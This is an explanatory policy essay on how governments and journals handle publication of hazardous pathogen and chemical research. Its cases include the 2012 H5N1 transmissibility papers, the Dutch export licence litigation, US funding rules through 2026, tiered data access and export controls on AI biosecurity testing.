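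## Choosing a rule for hazardous biological and chemical research

A paper about a dangerous virus is more clearly speech than a file of model weights is, and readers who want to misuse it also need a laboratory, materials and practical experience. But the worst outcome may be a pandemic. The best-known test of how to handle such papers came in 2011 and 2012, when the United States tried voluntary review and the Netherlands required a licence for the same research.

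### Two bird flu papers

H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. By May 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 604 human cases, 357 of them fatal. Nearly all the patients had been close to infected poultry, and nobody knew whether the virus could ever spread easily between people.

Two groups with American government funding tried to find out. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each produced a modified virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent his paper to the American journal *Science*. Kawaoka sent his to the British journal *Nature*. According to *Publishing Scientific Papers with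 Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012), the agency that funded the work did not know the results could be misused until Fouchier and Kawaoka submitted their manuscripts.

American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. The board had no legal power over publication, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. On November 21 it advised the journals to publish the conclusions but share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* reports that the board had never recommended such a restriction before. Both journals delayed publication during the debate, and in January leading flu researchers agreed to pause related experiments.

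In February 2012 the WHO brought together 22 scientists and health officials, who favoured publishing the papers in full. The Dutch government told its parliament that no experts on security or weapons proliferation had attended (Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012)). The participants were therefore better placed to judge how the papers would help health officials than how they would help an attacker.

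The board met again on March 29 and 30 to read revised manuscripts and hear a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's after some clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The modified viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, and the majority thought the data might help officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The minority believed that Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling" and doubted that surveillance programmes could use them soon.

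Eighteen experts read the same manuscript and heard the same briefing but disagreed about how dangerous the virus was. A licensing office would have faced the same uncertainty.

### Why redaction failed

New evidence was only part of the reason for the board's reversal. In *One Study, Two Paths* (2012), board member Ken Berns says officials "couldn't make redaction work". They had no good international system for sending the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. So the board had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

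Export law was one of the obstacles. If university researchers agree to withhold part of a paper, that part loses the exemption for fundamental research, and sending it to a foreign health ministry may need a licence. GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) reports that even for the board's own meeting, the American and Dutch governments had to issue special licences before foreign experts could read the revised papers, and the experts had to hand back their copies.

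Redaction therefore made it harder to share the details with the people they were meant for. Indonesia, Egypt and Vietnam had suffered most of the human cases, but none of them belongs to the Australia Group, whose members can receive some biological technology without a licence under the EAR. The WHO also worried that countries would stop sharing virus samples if others kept the resulting research from them.

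Gottron and Shea describe a similar problem with grants. Under the rules in 2012, research stopped counting as fundamental if the grant gave the government a right to review papers for security reasons. A funder that included this right as a precaution could bring the whole project under export control, and foreign students in the laboratory might then have needed deemed export licences to take part.

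The earlier model of waiting can be adapted to show what the missing option cost. As before, publishing is worth 100, and it does 1,000 of harm if the work is dangerous, which has probability *q*. Assume that sharing the details only with vetted people keeps 80 of the benefit and, because some details leak, does 100 of harm if the work is dangerous:

Value of publishing everything = 100 − 1,000*q*

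Value of restricted sharing = 80 − 100*q*

Restricted sharing is better when *q* is above about 2.2%. At *q* = 5% it is worth 75, while publishing everything is worth 50 and publishing nothing is worth 0. At that value, a board that cannot restrict access should publish everything.

These numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on how much of the benefit restricted sharing keeps. The WHO group thought a redacted paper would add nothing of value. If restricted sharing keeps only 50 of the benefit, it is worth 45 at *q* = 5%, and publishing everything is slightly better.

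### The Dutch export licence

Many Dutch officials wanted to block Fouchier's paper but had no law designed for the purpose. Slides from a 2015 meeting, hosted by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA, 2021), describe an export licence as "the only instrument available". Officials could require one because the EU's dual-use rules listed the virus and the technology for producing it, and *Science* was outside the EU.

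Fouchier at first planned to publish without a licence. A ministry spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines, according to *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. He told American public radio that once he formally submitted the revised paper, *Science* would have a First Amendment right to publish it. The Dutch government therefore had to act before the manuscript reached the United States.

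Fouchier applied for an export licence under protest on April 24, 2012, and the Dutch government granted it three days later. Bleker (2012) told parliament in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*, the letter announcing the decision, that he had taken account of the American board's advice and the US government's acceptance of it. The Dutch government could have refused the licence, but it relied partly on a voluntary American review to decide whether to do so. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

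### What the Dutch courts decided

Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that Fouchier had never needed a licence. Both sides accepted that the EU rules covered H5N1 and related technology, so the dispute was about two exemptions. Charatsis sets out the arguments in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*.

The first exemption was for "basic scientific research", which the regulation defined as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles or observable facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Fouchier said he wanted to understand the genetic principles behind airborne transmission. The Dutch foreign ministry replied that the individual experiments had practical aims, even if the project's aim was general.

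In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. The court held that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal", according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013). It added that judges should read the exemptions strictly and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic research.

That test seems too strict. Nearly every experiment has a practical goal at the bench, even if the scientist only wants to learn something, so the exemption might protect little besides theory. But Fouchier had weakened his own case. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who followed the dispute, recalls in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) that Fouchier had at other times described his aim as preventing bird flu or finding vaccines.

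The other exemption was for information "in the public domain". Fouchier argued that his methods had been in the scientific literature since 2000 and that the mutations had appeared in earlier pandemics. The ministry answered that his steps and results were new, and that acceptance by a leading journal proved it. The court agreed. This part of the ruling is more convincing, because known methods can still produce unpublished know-how.

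In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding who was right. Fouchier had received his licence without conditions, so winning could not improve his position, and the lower court should not have heard the case. A Dutch researcher who gets a licence therefore cannot find out in court whether he needed it. Van der Bruggen thought a researcher would have to sue before applying, or after a refusal, but few scientists with a finished paper would wait years for an answer.

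The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 papers a year on listed pathogens. Licensing every paper would take a lot of work, and the list could still miss a new threat. Fouchier pointed out that the ruling did not apply to H7N9, a bird flu that had killed 43 people in China that year, because the list did not include it.

The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a permanent independent commission to advise researchers on such questions. The Dutch government rejected the idea in October 2014, saying its own offices had enough expertise. That was probably a mistake, given how heavily the government had relied on an outside board in 2012.

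### American policy since 2012

The dispute led American policy to focus on earlier stages of research. A policy issued in March 2012 required agencies to search their life science projects for certain kinds of experiment on listed pathogens and toxins. Gottron and Shea report that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) found 785 projects using those pathogens and toxins and judged only 10 to be of concern. An agency that could not reduce the risk in other ways could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or stop funding it.

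In May 2024 the White House announced a broader policy covering federally funded "dual-use research of concern" and work on pathogens altered in ways that might make them more likely to cause a pandemic. It required researchers and their institutions to identify such projects and plan how to manage the risks, including how to communicate the results.

The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement. The order also cut off federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and paused it in the United States until the new policy was ready. Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen in ways that may make it spread more easily, infect new species or cause worse disease.

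The replacement, the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026), holds that some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the policy ends federal support for dangerous gain-of-function work, with implementation planned for mid-November. A government board will review proposals that might fall into this category, and researchers must keep checking their own projects and name any foreign collaborators. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy sets up a group to monitor developments in biology that uses AI but does not ban funding for it.

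All of these policies act mainly on funding and on how scientists conduct research. Grant terms under the 2012 and 2024 policies could influence what funded scientists published, but neither policy required a licence to publish. The 2026 policy's prohibitions likewise apply to federal funding. A separate draft biosafety policy from NIH (2026) concerns how laboratories handle biohazards.

Unlike a publication licence, a funding ban can stop a dangerous result from being produced, but then nobody learns what the research would have shown. The American Society for Microbiology says the 2026 policy defines some categories so broadly that it will hold back work on infectious diseases.

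Funding rules also miss research that the government does not fund. In 2009 the government paid for only about 53% of basic research and 42% of applied research in the United States. The 2026 policy leaves privately funded work to a working group, which will consider further regulation or legislation. The rules can also miss projects that produce dangerous results by accident. In 2001 researchers studying mousepox unexpectedly produced a virus that defeated vaccination in mice, and Gottron and Shea doubt that the 2012 policy would have identified that project.

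### Tiered access to sensitive data

In 2012 the editors of *Science* supported an international system for giving sensitive findings to people who needed them. *Nature*'s editors said they would not consider redacting papers or limiting access in future. In 2025 *Science* published a paper under the kind of arrangement its editors had supported.

The paper is the study of DNA order screening mentioned earlier, published in October 2025 by Wittmann and colleagues in a project led by Microsoft. Working only on computers, the team used AI to design more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins and found that the software DNA suppliers use to check orders missed many of them. They warned suppliers and governments before publishing. After the suppliers updated their software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

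Anyone can read the paper, but IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva, holds the most sensitive data and code. It sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it could be. Applicants explain who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts decides each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. IBBIS can release material more widely if the danger passes, and there is a plan for another organisation to take over if it closes.

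Under the EAR, the article is published but the restricted files are not, so sending a foreign researcher controlled technology from the files may need an export licence even after the committee has approved the request. If the files contain controlled American technology, American re-export rules still apply even though a Swiss organisation holds them. Some of the files may not be controlled, since a list of altered proteins is not necessarily technology for making a listed toxin.

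This arrangement supplies much of what the board lacked in 2012, but it does not remove the export problem. BIS could create a licence exception for approved access systems, with conditions on who may receive the data and how they must store it. Without one, each applicant may need approval from two bodies that ask much the same questions.

A private committee could also favour well-known universities over a small laboratory in a poor country, even when the laboratory has a better reason for its request. IBBIS could make such bias easier to detect by publishing how many requests it refuses, from which regions and on what grounds.

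### Restricting new pathogen data

AI has added a reason to restrict data that no human reader would find useful. A model trained on a table linking thousands of small genetic changes to how well a virus infects cells might learn to predict which changes make a virus more dangerous, even though the table contains no instructions for making one.

In February 2026, researchers proposed in *Science* that governments sort biological data into five "biosecurity data levels", modelled on the safety levels that laboratories use for live pathogens. Most data would remain open. The strictest levels would cover a small amount of new data that could help AI models learn dangerous traits, and approved researchers would work with those data on secure computer systems.

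The focus on new data makes sense because old data are hard to withdraw. When the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its biological model Evo 2, it left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. The model did poorly on those viruses, as the institute intended, but other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training it on public virus data. Leaving data out of one model gives limited protection if anyone can download the data and train the model on them.

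The proposal would be much easier to apply before an experiment than after it. A funder could classify the expected data when it awards the grant, so the researchers would know from the start that they could not post the data publicly. Many funders and journals now require scientists to share their data. They would need to change those rules, or a scientist might have to break a grant condition to follow a safety rule.

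The main objection is that health laboratories tracking an outbreak need to compare new virus sequences with other countries' within days. Routine sequences from patients and animals should therefore stay open, and any restriction should cover only experiments that systematically measure dangerous traits. That line will sometimes be hard to draw, because the same measurements can help scientists choose a vaccine strain.

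### When AI safety tests fall under export control

AI companies need to share dangerous information privately and don't want to publish it. Before releasing a model, a company may ask biologists to test whether the model can help someone make a weapon. The testers' questions, the model's answers and the final report may all contain controlled technology. Because they are confidential, the publication rule does not exempt them.

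Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an American tester in Washington who emails results to a British colleague in Palo Alto, which may be a deemed export to Britain. A licence can take a month or more, but companies often want to finish testing in a few weeks, so they may leave foreign experts out or test less thoroughly.

The EAR often pose no obstacle in this example, because Britain belongs to the Australia Group. The ITAR are much stricter. They cover information about biological agents designed or modified for military use, and their usual exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia don't apply to it. A tester may not know which set of rules applies until the model answers.

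Publishing the results would free them from the EAR, but no sensible company would publish a model's most dangerous answers for that reason. It might publish a summary without the dangerous details, but that would be of little use to the expert who has to check whether the model's advice was correct.

Both agencies can grant multi-year authorisations for repeated transfers to named people, which would help a company that uses the same testers each time. Bloomfield and colleagues also want clear guidance, faster decisions and narrow exemptions for approved testing organisations. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for general authorisations that would cover tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

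A narrow exemption seems right, provided it covers fixing a model as well as testing it. It should require secure storage and records that officials can inspect. A complete exemption would go too far, because export liability also gives companies a reason to find out what their models might reveal to foreign users.

### Chemical research

Chemical weapons do not spread from person to person, and many of the ingredients for the best-known ones are already controlled. The case for leaving papers unrestricted is therefore stronger for chemistry than for research on pandemic viruses.

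Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in secret. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on the programme, published what he said were their structures in a 2008 book. American diplomats avoided discussing the book, partly because attention might spread the information. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not add Novichok agents to the treaty's control lists until 2019, after Sergei Skripal was poisoned with one in England. Britain blamed Russia, which would not have needed the book to make the agent. There is no public sign that anyone used the book to make a weapon, though that is weak evidence that nobody tried.

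Silence about the agents also did harm, because governments could not easily list substances they would not discuss. A better response to a newly published chemical weapon is to control its ingredients quickly. To do that, officials need to learn about the paper before it appears, and voluntary review can give them that notice.

In 2022 Urbina and colleagues at an American drug company reported that an AI model for designing medicines could also suggest thousands of potentially lethal molecules within hours. They described the risk but did not publish the new molecules. Regulators and other companies needed to know about the risk, but hardly any of them needed the list.

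### One virus paper under three policies

In a hypothetical case, a university laboratory in Ohio, funded by a private foundation, accidentally discovers that a listed animal virus can gain a trait that would make it far more dangerous to people. The draft paper contains a warning, data that would help health laboratories recognise the trait, and a full protocol. The federal funding policy does not cover the project, and the EAR allow the laboratory to publish everything without a licence.

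| | Licence before publication | Voluntary review with tiered access | Leaving publication free |
|---|---|---|---|
| The warning | Public once officials clear it | Public within weeks | Public at once |
| The data for health laboratories | Officials decide who gets them | An expert committee decides who gets them | Public |
| The protocol | Officials can go to court to stop it | The authors withhold it if they accept the advice | Public |
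| Foreign health laboratories | May need export licences for anything withheld | May need export licences for anything withheld | Need no licence |
| If the authors refuse to cooperate | They risk prosecution | They can publish everything | No one asks them to cooperate |
| If a foreign laboratory publishes first | A refusal loses most of its value | Restricted access loses most of its value | Little changes |

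Voluntary review with tiered access is the best choice for this paper if the authors are willing. Publishing the warning alone would provide much of the benefit, a limited number of laboratories need the data, and very few people need the protocol. The reviewers should contact BIS before the authors agree to withhold anything, so that any export licences are ready when the warning appears. The authors should also set a date for reconsidering the restrictions, since a new vaccine or a foreign paper could make them pointless.

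Requiring a licence would be justified if the authors insisted on publishing a protocol that would let an ordinary laboratory make a virus capable of causing a pandemic. Congress would have to create the power to require one and include the court safeguards described earlier. The law should define the dangerous result and apply wherever the journal is. The Dutch approach required a licence to send a manuscript out of the EU, so it was unclear whether a paper in a Dutch journal would have needed one, although foreigners could have read it just as easily.

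Most research on dangerous pathogens needs neither a licence nor restricted access. In its 2012 search, NIH found that only about 1.3% of the projects using listed pathogens and toxins were of concern. The agency was judging its own grants and may have missed some, but even if the true figure were five times higher, requiring a licence for every paper on a listed pathogen would mostly delay harmless work. Papers that improve diagnosis, track an outbreak or test a vaccine should normally appear without delay. For most chemistry, governments should leave publication unrestricted and focus on controlling ingredients and equipment.

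If a planned experiment could produce a pandemic virus, its funder and the scientists should agree before work begins on what they would publish, who would hold the unpublished details and which foreign laboratories would need them. If they cannot agree, the funder has good reason not to pay for the experiment.
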